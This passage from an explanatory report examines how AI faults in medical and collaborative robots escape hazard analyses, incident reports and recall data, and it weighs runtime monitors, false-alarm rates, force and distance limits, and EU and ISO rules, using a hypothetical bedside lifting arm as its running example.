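*A Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) risk assessment template* (*Journal of Risk and Reliability*, 2026) is a more recent proposal, made specifically for cobots. It is meant for integrators, the companies that install robots in a workplace and must assess the risks. A shared template can make assessments more consistent, but it will help with AI faults only if it prompts integrators to examine what a model has learned.

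Neither Campean and colleagues nor Schmitt and colleagues tested whether their version of FMEA finds more faults than the ordinary one. Campean and colleagues describe their traffic-sign example as a preliminary validation. It shows that engineers can apply the categories, but doesn't show that they would have missed any faults without them. Validation is a wider problem in the field. Haggy and colleagues cite a 2021 review of risk assessment for collaborative robots, which found that many proposed methods were too complex for individual uses and had not been properly validated.

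A fair test would use a robot whose AI faults are already known from trials. Several teams who hadn't seen the results would analyse the design, some with ordinary FMEA and others with an adapted version or STPA. Researchers could then count how many of the known faults each team listed, and how many of the dangerous movements the team's safety rules would have prevented. The two counts might favour different methods, because the rule about the forearm's weight would prevent the harmful push even if a team hadn't listed bandages as a cause.

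## What incident reports show about the cause of failures

A hazard analysis covers only the failures that someone thought of. Incident reports can reveal others, because a nurse can report a bad lift even if no one predicted that a film dressing would cause an error in the pose model. But people can report only what they notice, and an AI fault may produce very few noticeable signs.

### From a wrong movement to a public record

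If a bedside robot arm pushes too hard on a patient's bandaged forearm in an American hospital, several things have to happen before the event appears in public data.

1. Somebody notices that the lift went wrong.
2. They suspect the robot, and not the patient's sore joint or their own handling.
3. The hospital, the nurse or the maker sends a report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.
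4. Somebody chooses a code for the type of problem.
5. The maker investigates and decides on a cause.
6. If the maker finds a defect, it may recall the product, which can mean correcting it without taking it away.

Silent failures tend to be lost at the first two steps. Suppose that in one year an AI fault leads to 100 harmful pushes on bandaged arms, and cracked brackets lead to 10 harmful pushes. Staff can see a cracked bracket, so they report 8 of the 10. They notice only 20 of the pushes on bandaged arms, attribute most of those to a sore arm, and report 3. Brackets then appear in nearly three times as many reports as the AI fault, although the AI fault did harm ten times as often.

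Fear of blame can reduce reporting further, especially if the nurse pressed the button that confirmed the lift. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, included both a failure to recognise and report harm and a culture of blame among its ten main concerns for 2026.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for incident reports on 903 devices that the FDA had authorised. They searched safety notices published in 18 European countries and the FDA's database, which combines compulsory reports from makers with voluntary ones from health professionals. They found no reports in either source for 826 of the devices, yet makers recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. The search relied on matching product names and may have missed some reports, but a lack of reports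 is weak evidence that a device works well.

An absence of incident reports is also much weaker evidence than the failure-free trials described earlier, because in a trial somebody checks every lift. A thousand lifts without a report may include many bad ones that nobody recognised.

### Who decides on the cause

The manufacturer usually determines the cause reported for a failure. According to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025), the analysis behind a recall comes mainly from the manufacturer's own quality system, and the FDA checks whether the reasoning makes sense. The manufacturer is in the best position to investigate because it has the model and the logs, but it also has a financial interest in finding a cause outside its product.

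A maker can honestly identify the wrong cause of a failure. After the push on the bandaged forearm, a technician tests the motors, brakes and sensors, and they all pass. The error log is empty, and the nurse had confirmed the elbow's position on the screen. From these accurate findings alone, someone could reasonably conclude that the nurse made a mistake or that the device had no problem.

The available codes can make AI faults hard to identify. Ren and colleagues used an international list with 27 main categories of device problem. It has separate categories for mechanical, electrical and usage problems, but its software category covers both hand-written programs and AI. A wrong elbow position could be recorded as "software", "output", "usage" or "no identified problem", depending on who fills in the form.

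Among the recalled devices, usage problems were the most common category, reported for 12 devices, followed by software problems for 11 and output problems for 10. The paper concludes that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. But the same device could have reports in several categories, so the data show only that these 12 devices had both a usage report and a recall.

The paper also suggests that usage problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings unlike those it was developed for. If the maker's specification covers those settings, as it covers bandaged forearms, the event is an AI fault recorded as a usage problem. Some reports contain too little information to tell. Eighteen devices had reports coded as containing insufficient information, and makers recalled nine of those devices.

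### The TruDi navigation system

The best-known dispute about an AI device and surgical injuries involves the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The surgeon moves the instruments, so the system isn't a robot, but like the bedside arm, it can cause an injury by giving a wrong position while appearing to work normally.

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. These reports, all unconfirmed, describe at least 10 injuries between late 2021 and November 2025, including a punctured skull base, a leak of cerebrospinal fluid and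 two strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients are suing, and each alleges that the AI contributed to her injury. Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that somebody was using TruDi when an adverse event occurred, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. The FDA cautions that such reports may be incomplete and are not intended to establish causes.

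The model's function makes the cause harder to identify. According to Acclarent, the model identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the physician chooses. Most of the injury reports allege a slightly different problem, that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. A model that mislabelled an artery could mislead a surgeon in this way, but so could a faulty tracking sensor or a poor match between the patient's head and the scan on the screen.

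In one of the lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery. Even if that is true, it shows that the surgeon was wrong about where he was operating, but not why.

The rise in reports is large. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is 25 a year, or about nine times as many. Chance is an unlikely explanation. A count of eight is compatible with a true average of up to about 16 over the same period, which would still be only about five a year. But the number of reports depends on three things:

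expected reports = *N* × *p* × *r*

where *N* is the number of operations, *p* the chance of a problem in each one and *r* the chance that somebody reports it. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and were three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold even if the device had stayed exactly as safe.

A fair comparison would therefore start with reports per 10,000 operations before and after the change. It should also account for reporting habits, which publicity about AI or a lawsuit could alter, and for anything else that changed at the same time, such as other parts of the software or the difficulty of the operations. Comparing TruDi with a similar navigation system without machine learning over the same years would help, because a general rise in reporting should affect both. Until someone makes these comparisons, the increase in reports is a strong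 reason to investigate TruDi, but it doesn't establish that the model caused any injuries.

Some AI errors are easier for users to identify. Reuters also describes a report alleging that the algorithm in Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, mislabels fetal structures. A specialist can check such a label against the image on the same screen, but a surgeon who relies on TruDi to locate an instrument may have nothing comparable to check the location against.

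### What recalls attribute to the model

Recalls should be more informative than individual reports because the maker has to give a reason for each one. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate reported for all devices authorised by the same route.

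About 96.6% of the devices went their first year without a recall, so the 43% figure is not the share of devices recalled within a year. The recalled devices averaged three recalls each. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This could be because their makers missed AI faults that trials on patients would have revealed, but such trials can also reveal poor hardware or a confusing screen.

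The study sorted the makers' stated causes for 182 recalls into diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls), delayed or lost functions (44), physical hazards (14), biochemical hazards (13) and changes after release. Most of these are effects rather than causes. A measurement can be wrong because a sensor drifted, a programmer made a mistake or a model learned the wrong pattern. The study doesn't attribute any of the recalls to the model itself because its categories don't allow for that.

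Chen and colleagues compared the FDA's root-cause labels for 162 recalls of AI devices with those for about 43,100 recalls of other devices. These labels are closer to what an investigator needs. The table shows the five most common labels for AI devices, plus use error.

| Root cause given for the recall | AI devices | Share of AI device recalls | Share of other recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% | 7% |
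| Under investigation by the firm | 37 | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% | 14% |
| Process design | 11 | 7% | 2% |
| Process control | 11 | 7% | 11% |
| Use error | 2 | 1% | 1% |

None of the labels in the study refers to a learned model. "Software design" could describe either a bug in an AI device's menu or a gap in its training data. The labels therefore don't show how many of the recalls in the first two rows, which make up 65% of the total, came from AI faults. It could be all of them or none.

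The share of recalls still under investigation is more than twice as high for AI devices. This might be because their failures are harder to explain, or only because their recalls are more recent.

Use error accounts for only 2 of the 162 recalls, although usage problems were prominent in the study by Ren and colleagues. These findings needn't conflict, because the study covers problems that people reported, while the recall data list makers' reasons for correcting a product. A maker that blames the user has less reason to recall a product, so events wrongly attributed to users may never reach the recall data.

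Some corrected AI faults will be missing too. Lee and colleagues note that their study excludes software updates that makers didn't label as recalls. If the maker of the bedside arm retrained its model on bandaged forearms and released the new version as a routine improvement, a study of recalls would not count the fault.

### Failures of a crash-cart robot

Published lists of robot failures have a similar problem, even when researchers watched the failures happen. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, studied a robotic crash cart, a trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment and uses lights and sound to guide staff to the item they need. From three years of field studies in emergency medicine, they identified four types of communication failure: speech, timing, comprehension and search. An earlier taxonomy from the same line of research described breakdowns in communication,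 timing and coordination during real clinical use.

These types describe what the user experiences. Suppose a nurse asks for adrenaline and the robot lights up the wrong drawer. The nurse would describe the same failure whether the microphone was damaged, a colleague had put the adrenaline in a different drawer from the one on the robot's list, an alarm had made the room louder than the specification allows, or the speech model had misheard a clear request in an ordinary room.

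Batra and colleagues address part of this by distinguishing two perspectives. A system-perspective error starts in the robot's components or algorithms. A user-perspective error is a failure the person experiences, which can happen even when the hardware and software work correctly. They recommend labelling events from both perspectives. That would help, but the system perspective still groups a broken sensor with a bad algorithm.

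They then induced the four types of failure in a study with 41 participants in a laboratory and a hospital. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so no technical fault caused these failures. Participants still reacted with confusion, annoyance and frustration. As the failures were repeated, their confusion fell and their frustration rose. These reactions may therefore help to show that an interaction has gone wrong, but they can't identify a faulty part, because they occurred in this study even though no part was faulty.

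### A list of 126 humanoid events

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) sorts 126 events involving people and humanoid robots into 12 "accident modes", including 13 cases of "perception-error motion" and 7 of "control/power fault". These counts don't establish that perception errors cause nearly twice as many accidents as control and power faults, though they look like a direct comparison between AI faults and mechanical ones.

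The events come from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, not from a register of injuries. They involve tasks such as assembly, carrying and handing over tools, and none of the robots were caring for patients. The events also can't show how often the robots fail, because nobody knows how many hours they ran without incident or how many failures were never filmed or published.

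The 12 modes also describe different kinds of thing, as a regrouping shows.

| What the label describes | Modes and number of events | Total |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to a person or object | Fall onto a human (18), arm or torso strike (15), crush or pinch at handover (12), dropped object or tool (11), leg swing contact (10), tool-related harm (9) | 75 |
| The situation or task | Navigation conflict (9), co-carry instability (8), stop or restart mishap (6) | 23 |
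| A suspected cause | Perception-error motion (13), control or power fault (7) | 20 |
| The person's reaction | Startle reaction (8) | 8 |

If a robot misjudges where a worker is standing and hits him with its arm, the event is both a perception error and an arm strike. The totals add up to 126, so someone must have chosen a single mode for each event. Some of the 15 arm strikes may have started with a perception error. Some of the 13 perception errors may have started with a dirty lens or poor light, which would make the cause mechanical or environmental.

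Wen partly separates cause from effect in a second list, which groups 241 warning signs by where they originated. Balance and movement account for 29%, handling of objects for 23% and perception for 18%. The paper concludes that most risks arise from instability and poor grip rather than from perception or control faults. Two people labelled the events and agreed well on the warning signs, but the evidence they saw was biased. Half of the events come from videos, which can show a foot slipping without showing that the robot had misjudged the height of the floor.

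The perceptual warning signs include a blocked view and low confidence. The bedside arm's pose model had a clear view of the bandage and its confidence was 99.1%, so neither sign would have been present.

### What a report would have to contain

To tell the four causes apart, an investigator needs the evidence for the replay test described earlier and a few facts that only the people who were in the room can provide.

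| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Tests of the sensors, motors and camera after the event | Whether a mechanical fault explains it |
| Settings, and what the staff and patient did | Whether there was a human cause |
| Light, dressing, posture and surroundings, with the specification in force that day | Whether the conditions were within the limits |
| Versions of the model and the other software | What to replay, and which other robots share the fault |
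| Camera images and sensor readings from before and during the event | Whether the model received good data |
| The output and confidence of each stage | Where the first wrong output appeared |

The model's confidence score in an incident report is useful mainly for judging the safeguards. If the pose model was only 55% confident and the arm moved anyway, either the maker set no suitable threshold or the robot didn't apply it. The score isn't enough to identify the cause, because an AI fault and sunlight beyond the specified limit could each produce high or low confidence.

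Two reports of the same event can differ in how much they help to find the cause. One might read, "Arm pushed too hard, patient in pain, device tested and found normal." The other might add that the patient's forearm had a white gauze bandage, that the room was at 800 lux, and that version 4.2 of the pose model put the elbow five centimetres above its position in the saved images. With the second report, the maker has something specific to test on other patients, and other hospitals using version 4.2 can learn that they may have the same problem.

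A nurse could report the bandage and perhaps the lighting, but the robot has to record the rest automatically. The amount of data is manageable. At ten images a second and one megabyte per image, a ten-second lift takes up 100 megabytes, and 50 lifts a day take up 5 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the images show patients in bed.

Saving images only when someone presses stop would miss silent failures, because nobody would have a reason to press it. If the arm deletes its images every evening and the patient mentions a bruise the next morning, the investigator has only the first kind of report. Hospitals also need to count every lift, including uneventful ones. Otherwise, a rise in reports will be as hard to interpret as it was with TruDi.

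### ECRI's extension to AI errors

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of device problems since 1972, to explicitly cover suspected AI errors. Hospitals and clinicians can report wrong outputs, unsafe behaviour and near misses. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found, which gives hospitals an opinion independent of the manufacturer.

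It also accepts suspicions, which matters because users often can't tell whether an AI made a mistake. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The AI tools they encountered most often were programs that write up clinical conversations, so the survey is weak evidence about robots. Unlike a wrong sentence in a patient's notes, which someone can reread later, a wrong elbow position is lost unless the robot saves it.

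The announcement includes no request for the model version, logged inputs, confidence or operating conditions. ECRI's *Report a Device Problem*, the form it used before the extension, had a text box for a detailed description of the hazard or problem. A guide listed in ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* covers where to report a problem, which types of event to report and how to find out whether a device uses AI. Finding out whether the device uses AI is a sensible first step, because a nurse who doesn't know that a learned model locates the elbow has no reason to suspect the model.

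Asking for only basic details at first probably brings in more reports, because few nurses could give the model version. ECRI's investigators can request the technical details later, but will get them only if the robot recorded them and the hospital or maker agrees to share them.

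## Detecting AI faults during use and limiting the harm

To protect a patient from an AI fault, the robot or someone beside it has to detect the wrong output during the movement, or other safeguards have to keep the movement harmless. An incident report is written after the injury, so it can protect only later patients.

### Why the self-tests pass

A hardware self-test compares a part's output with a known reference, such as the zero reading expected from an unloaded force sensor. These tests still pass when the pose model misplaces a patient's bandaged elbow, because the robot has no reference for the elbow's true position.

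Simple self-tests can miss hardware faults too. *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* (Goonetilleke and Khalid, 2026) describes a prototype cobot that follows hand gestures through a webcam and monitors its operator's eyes through tracking glasses. On the day of the trials, the glasses had a hardware fault but kept sending gaze data even when nobody was wearing them, so a test for missing data would have passed. In two recorded sessions the gaze data were inactive, and the software treated the gaze check as passed. A bedside arm should not start a lift if one of its monitors has stopped working.

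### Confidence, disagreement and unfamiliar images

The simplest monitor for a learned model is a confidence threshold. Goonetilleke and Khalid's prototype ignores a hand if the detector's confidence is below 0.7, and keeps the last accepted gesture if the gesture classifier's confidence is below 0.7. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* (Khan, Tumrani and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that keep a live computer model of a worker, also includes safe or degraded operation at low confidence among its requirements.

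Thresholds help with blurred or dim images, which often lower a model's confidence, but not with the bandaged elbow, which the pose model misplaced with 99.1% confidence. When a threshold rejects an output, falling back to the last accepted one is reasonable for a hand gesture. But if the bedside arm's last accepted command was "raise the cradle", it would keep pushing.

Monitors can also measure disagreement, either between policies or between one policy's successive plans. One of the comparison methods in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) runs three policies and tracks changes in how far apart their proposed positions are. In the *FailureSpot* (2026) tests, the policy π0 planned 50 movements, carried out five and then planned again, so the remaining 45 overlapped with the new plan. A sudden difference between the two plans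 could serve as a warning. OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, so its plans don't overlap and can't be compared this way.

Disagreement between models is useful evidence of a problem, but models often share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of safety. Checking for disagreement can also be slow. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that many monitors need several action samples, additional model queries or heavy computation.

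A third approach is to detect images unlike the training data. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three such detectors on four image classifiers trained to recognise ten kinds of object and animal in small pictures. They set each detector to reject 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, then measured how many familiar ones it also rejected. The table shows the best and worst results across the 12 combinations of detector and classifier.

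| Unfamiliar pictures | Fewest familiar pictures rejected | Most familiar pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Other everyday objects | 46% | 72% |
| House numbers | 10% | 67% |
| Random noise | 0.5% | 99.8% |

The two results for random noise came from the same detector on different classifiers, so a maker can't assume that a detector will still work after an update to the pose model. Henriksson and colleagues tuned each detector once, not for each classifier, which may have made the results look worse. Newer detectors may also do better. But the everyday objects were the hardest to separate from the training pictures, and they are probably the closest match to a bandaged arm, which looks much like a bare one.

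Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images could miss errors and raise false alarms. The pose model may misplace an elbow in an image that resembles thousands of its training pictures, and it may handle a blue bandage correctly even though none appeared in those pictures.

### Checks against anatomy and physics

Engineers can also write rules about what is physically possible. Goonetilleke and Khalid's prototype checks the geometry of the fingers and overrules the classifier if, for example, it reports a pointing hand when no finger is extended. The classifier was right on 518 of 520 test samples. Both times it was wrong, it confused the "okay" sign with a relaxed hand, which the geometry rules should catch. However, all the samples came from one operator, and the researchers haven't yet measured how much the rules help with other people.

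The bedside arm's length check is a rule of this kind, and it accepted the misplaced elbow. A check works better if it uses evidence that the camera error can't affect. The earlier limit based on the forearm's measured weight does this because it relies on the force sensor.

Waiting for several consistent outputs filters out brief errors. The prototype accepts a new gesture only after recognizing it in ten consecutive images, which takes about 650 milliseconds. But a bandage can cause the same mistake in every image, in which case the wait only delays the wrong movement.

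### Models that watch for task failure

Some monitors judge the robot's behaviour instead of its elbow estimate. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to recognise when a robot has done something sensible but different from what it was told to do, such as lifting the red block instead of the blue one. The bedside arm would make the same kind of error if it lifted the patient's left arm when the nurse asked for the right.

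The examples of failure are recordings of successful tasks, each paired with a different instruction of the same type. The monitor is a vision-language model with three billion parameters. Its input is a single picture combining several moments from a recording. The model and three small classifiers attached to its internal layers vote on whether the robot followed the instruction.

| Test | I-FailSense accuracy | Best comparison model |
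|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks with matching and mismatched instructions | 90.6% | 69.5% |
| Failures in a different simulator | 89% | 70% |
| Recordings of real robots with matching and mismatched instructions | 74.3% | 75.4% |

The second test contained 400 failures and no successes, so it can't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise. The monitor's 89% detection rate is good, however, because most of the failures were physical mistakes, such as dropping an object, that were absent from its training data.

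The third test is the closest to hospital conditions. A monitor trained entirely on simulated tasks was right in only 56% to 62% of cases, depending on the number of camera views. After Grislain and colleagues retrained the three classifiers on real recordings, accuracy rose to 74.3%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model not trained for the task. Depending on how one reads the paper's measures, the retrained monitor either caught 70% of mismatches and wrongly flagged 21% of runs without one, or caught 79% and wrongly flagged 30%.

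I-FailSense also analyzes a complete recording, so its result would come after the lift. It could stop the robot from repeating a mistake or prompt the nurse to check the patient, but it couldn't interrupt a push.

Other monitors work during the movement. *RAFAIL* (2026) notes that running a vision-language model continuously adds substantial overhead, so its method uses one only beforehand, to mark which relationships between objects matter at each point in successful demonstrations. A smaller system then tracks those relationships while the robot works. For the bedside arm, one of them would be the cradle's position relative to the elbow.

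Somebody has to decide how high these monitors' scores can go before an alarm. The surgical-robot study sets the threshold for each task at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is similar to those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20. *FailureSpot* also uses successful runs, but its threshold varies over time to allow for moments when the score normally rises, such as when a gripper touches an object.

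The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 successful runs that the researchers might have recorded. About one in seven such sets (0.9¹⁹) would leave the true rate above 10%. The calculation does not estimate how many failures the monitor will miss, and it no longer holds if the ward's patients differ from those in the successful runs. *SAFECAST* addresses this last problem by using deliberately altered scenes to train the monitor and set its threshold.

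An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent harm. In the surgical-robot study, a failure counts as detected if the alarm comes at any point after the failure begins, and the delay is reported separately. If a bedside arm makes a harmful push in half a second, an alarm after one second would count as a detection but come too late to protect the patient.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the bedside arm's bad lifts and flags 5% of the good ones. On the general ward from the earlier example, 0.6% of lifts go wrong. Out of 10,000 lifts, 60 are bad and the monitor catches 57 of them. It also flags 497 of the 9,940 good lifts, so about nine in ten of its 554 alarms are false.

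The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*)

where *w* is the share of lifts that go wrong, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of good lifts that it flags. On the stroke ward, where 4.1% of lifts go wrong, the same monitor's alarms would be real 45% of the time. To reach 50% on the general ward, it could flag no more than about 0.57% of good lifts.

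At 50 lifts a day, nurses on the general ward would get nearly three alarms a day, but a real one only about every three and a half days. They might reasonably start dismissing the alarms. A monitor with the error rates I-FailSense had on real robots would be much worse, with about 98 of every 100 alarms being false.

Checking every image separately can make the problem worse. A ten-second lift has 100 images, and if the monitor had an independent 5% chance of flagging each good image, it would interrupt 99.4% of good lifts. The real figure would be lower because consecutive images are similar, but makers still need to measure false alarms per lift.

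The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the robot responds to an alarm. If it prompts the nurse to check the elbow while the forearm is still resting on the bed, a false alarm delays the work by a few seconds. A false alarm that stops the arm halfway through a lift can have more serious consequences.

### People as detectors

Nurses and patients can notice problems that the robot misses. The crash-cart study by Batra and colleagues provides some of the closest evidence on how people respond to such problems in healthcare. Of the 41 participants, 12 were health workers who used a cart stocked with medical supplies in a hospital training area. The other 29 were in a laboratory and used a cart stocked with items such as pencils and batteries. Most participants completed five trials in random order, four with a planned failure and one without.

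Every failure gave participants some sign that something was wrong. In the speech failure, the robot said "Open the drawer" without specifying which one. In the timing failure, it paused for three seconds, and in the comprehension failure, it announced that it hadn't understood. The search failure came closest to being silent, because the robot named and lit up the wrong drawer as if it were correct, but participants could still open the drawer and see that the item wasn't there. The mistake would have been harder to notice if the drawer had contained a similar-looking drug.

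Participants reported confusion, annoyance or frustration as their main emotion after 118 of the 153 failures in the main analysis (77%) and after 6 of the 36 successful trials (17%). If a robot recognised these emotions perfectly and raised an alarm each time, about 97 in 100 alarms would be false on a ward where 0.6% of lifts go wrong. A real robot would probably recognise emotions less accurately, especially in health workers who are used to hiding their feelings.

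The study didn't measure whether people notice failures. It also made the robot fail in about four out of five trials, far more often than on a ward where more than 99% of lifts go well. A nurse who has seen hundreds of good lifts may watch less closely than someone whose robot has just failed three times.

Participants mostly wanted the robot to respond to a failure in words, for example by asking for clarification or admitting a mistake. That is sensible when the robot misunderstands a request, but it can't report an undetected error, such as a misplaced elbow.

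Goonetilleke and Khalid designed their prototype to use its operator's stress as a warning. If the operator's pupils suddenly widen by more than 15%, the robot slows to a tenth of its maximum speed for three seconds. Their sources suggest that pupils react to stress within 300 to 500 milliseconds, slightly faster than a person can reach an emergency stop. Because of the faulty glasses, the researchers had to trigger the slowdown with a key, so they tested the robot's response but not its ability to detect stress.

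Patients can feel a harmful push, and many will cry out or pull away. A sedated patient may do neither, and someone with no feeling in their arm may not notice the push.

### Keeping a safe distance

Because every detector will miss some errors, a robot also needs limits that hold when its learned models are wrong. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers, among other uses, AI-controlled equipment whose safety functions don't use AI. Those functions must not rely on the AI's output either, because a speed limit that depends on the pose model's estimate of where the patient is will fail along with the model.

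For a robot that carries supplies, the main protection is distance. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula for the minimum separation, which in simplified form is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards the person. *T*ᵣ is the time the system needs to detect the person and react, *T*ₛ is the time the robot then needs to stop, and *B* is the distance it covers while braking. *C* allows for a hand or arm reaching past the point of detection, and *Z* for errors in the measured positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the usual assumption is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

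Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and stops in 0.3 seconds over a distance of 7.5 centimetres, and *C* and *Z* add up to 15 centimetres. If it reacts in 0.1 seconds, the minimum distance is

1.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.15 = 0.915 metres

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 21 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving. Goonetilleke and Khalid's camera-based prototype can take up to about 0.83 seconds to respond to an ordinary gesture. Its stop gesture needs only two consecutive images, which would reduce the delay to roughly 0.31 seconds.

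| Reaction time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.92 metres |
| 0.31 seconds | 1.36 metres |
| 0.83 seconds | 2.45 metres |

A robot that had to stay 2.45 metres from everyone could hardly move on a busy ward. Goonetilleke and Khalid judged their delay against a one-second guideline for comfortable computer use, which does not account for how far someone can walk during the delay. They also state that their stops are not certified safety functions, since they depend on an ordinary webcam and control software without a safety rating.

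The formula assumes that the system detects the person. If a learned detector takes an extra second to recognise someone in a wheelchair, the gap can close by another 2.1 metres. A safety-rated laser scanner avoids this error because it measures the distance to any object without having to recognise a person.

### Force limits for people who are already injured

The bedside arm relies on force limits instead of distance. ISO/TS 15066 limits sustained contact with the forearm to about 160 newtons of force and 180 newtons per square centimetre of pressure.

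The push on the bandaged forearm was 30 newtons, less than a fifth of the force limit. Even if all of that force went through one square centimetre at the edge of the cradle, the pressure would be only a sixth of the pressure limit. The robot arm could therefore hurt the patient while staying well within both limits.

The pressure limits come from tests on healthy adult volunteers, who reported when the pressure became painful. Those volunteers didn't have open wounds, healing fractures or the thin skin of many elderly patients. Pain is also a poor guide for someone with nerve damage, who could be injured before feeling anything. The limits are meant for occasional contact at work, but the bedside arm touches its patient during every lift.

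The maker therefore needs lower limits based on clinical evidence about the patients the robot will treat. A single low limit would leave heavy limbs without enough support. Basing the limit on each limb's measured weight partly solves this, but a nurse or physiotherapist may still have to set a lower one for an injured joint.

### When stopping can hurt someone

Stopping a robot when a fault occurs is usually safe in a factory but may not be in care. MammoBot, for example, holds up people with limited upper-body strength, so a stop that also withdrew the supports could cause a fall.

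The bedside arm has three main ways to stop, and each can cause harm. If it cuts power to the motors without applying brakes, a forearm held 20 centimetres above the bed will hit the mattress at about two metres per second. If it locks its joints, the forearm stays up, but a patient who has a muscle spasm will pull against a rigid arm. In normal operation, the arm gives way by a centimetre for every three newtons of force. Lowering the forearm slowly avoids both problems but might trap the nurse's hand or a drip line.

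The right choice depends on the stage of the lift. Before the cradle takes any weight, the arm can stay still. Once it is holding the forearm, it could keep supporting the measured weight while yielding to any additional force, and wait for the nurse to guide it down. The arm can do this with force sensors and a conventional controller, so a wrong elbow position wouldn't affect it.

False alarms make this choice more important. The monitor in the earlier example stops 554 lifts in 10,000, and 57 of those are bad lifts. If one in five bad lifts would injure the patient without a stop, the monitor prevents about 11 injuries. It does more harm than good if each stop has more than about a 2% chance of causing a similar injury. The maker can improve this balance by reducing false alarms, making stops gentler, or running as many checks as possible before the arm takes the patient's weight.

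### What current rules ask of learned parts

The rules depend on the robot's purpose, as intended by its manufacturer. In the European Union, a bedside arm intended for treatment or rehabilitation is a medical device. If it is also a machine, it must meet the EU's machinery requirements where these are more specific than the medical ones. A robot that only carries linen has no medical purpose, so machinery law applies to it directly.

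Makers of medical robots can borrow methods from ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard last revised in February 2025, but meeting it doesn't show that a robot is safe for patients. ISO 14971, the standard for medical-device risk management, requires makers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep collecting information after the product is on sale. Makers should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. These duties cover AI faults, such as a model misjudging the position of an elbow, as well as mechanical faults such as a broken motor, but ISO 14971 sets no accuracy target for learned models.

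TR 5469 deals with AI in safety functions more directly. As a technical report, it offers guidance but no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko Digital points out. Its planned successor is a series of technical specifications numbered 22440. The first part will set requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. The series was still in preparation in 2026. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which gives examples, on 11 April.

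The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions (Baker McKenzie, 2025). These products need a stricter conformity assessment. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from how this behaviour is intended to evolve, according to IBF Solutions.

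It isn't clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before delivery. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, most machine-learning components in safety functions would need the stricter assessment. Intertek may benefit from a broad interpretation because it sells testing services. A manufacturer could argue that a fixed model no longer evolves.

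The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, amends the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and a regulation on aviation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will become part of the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act.

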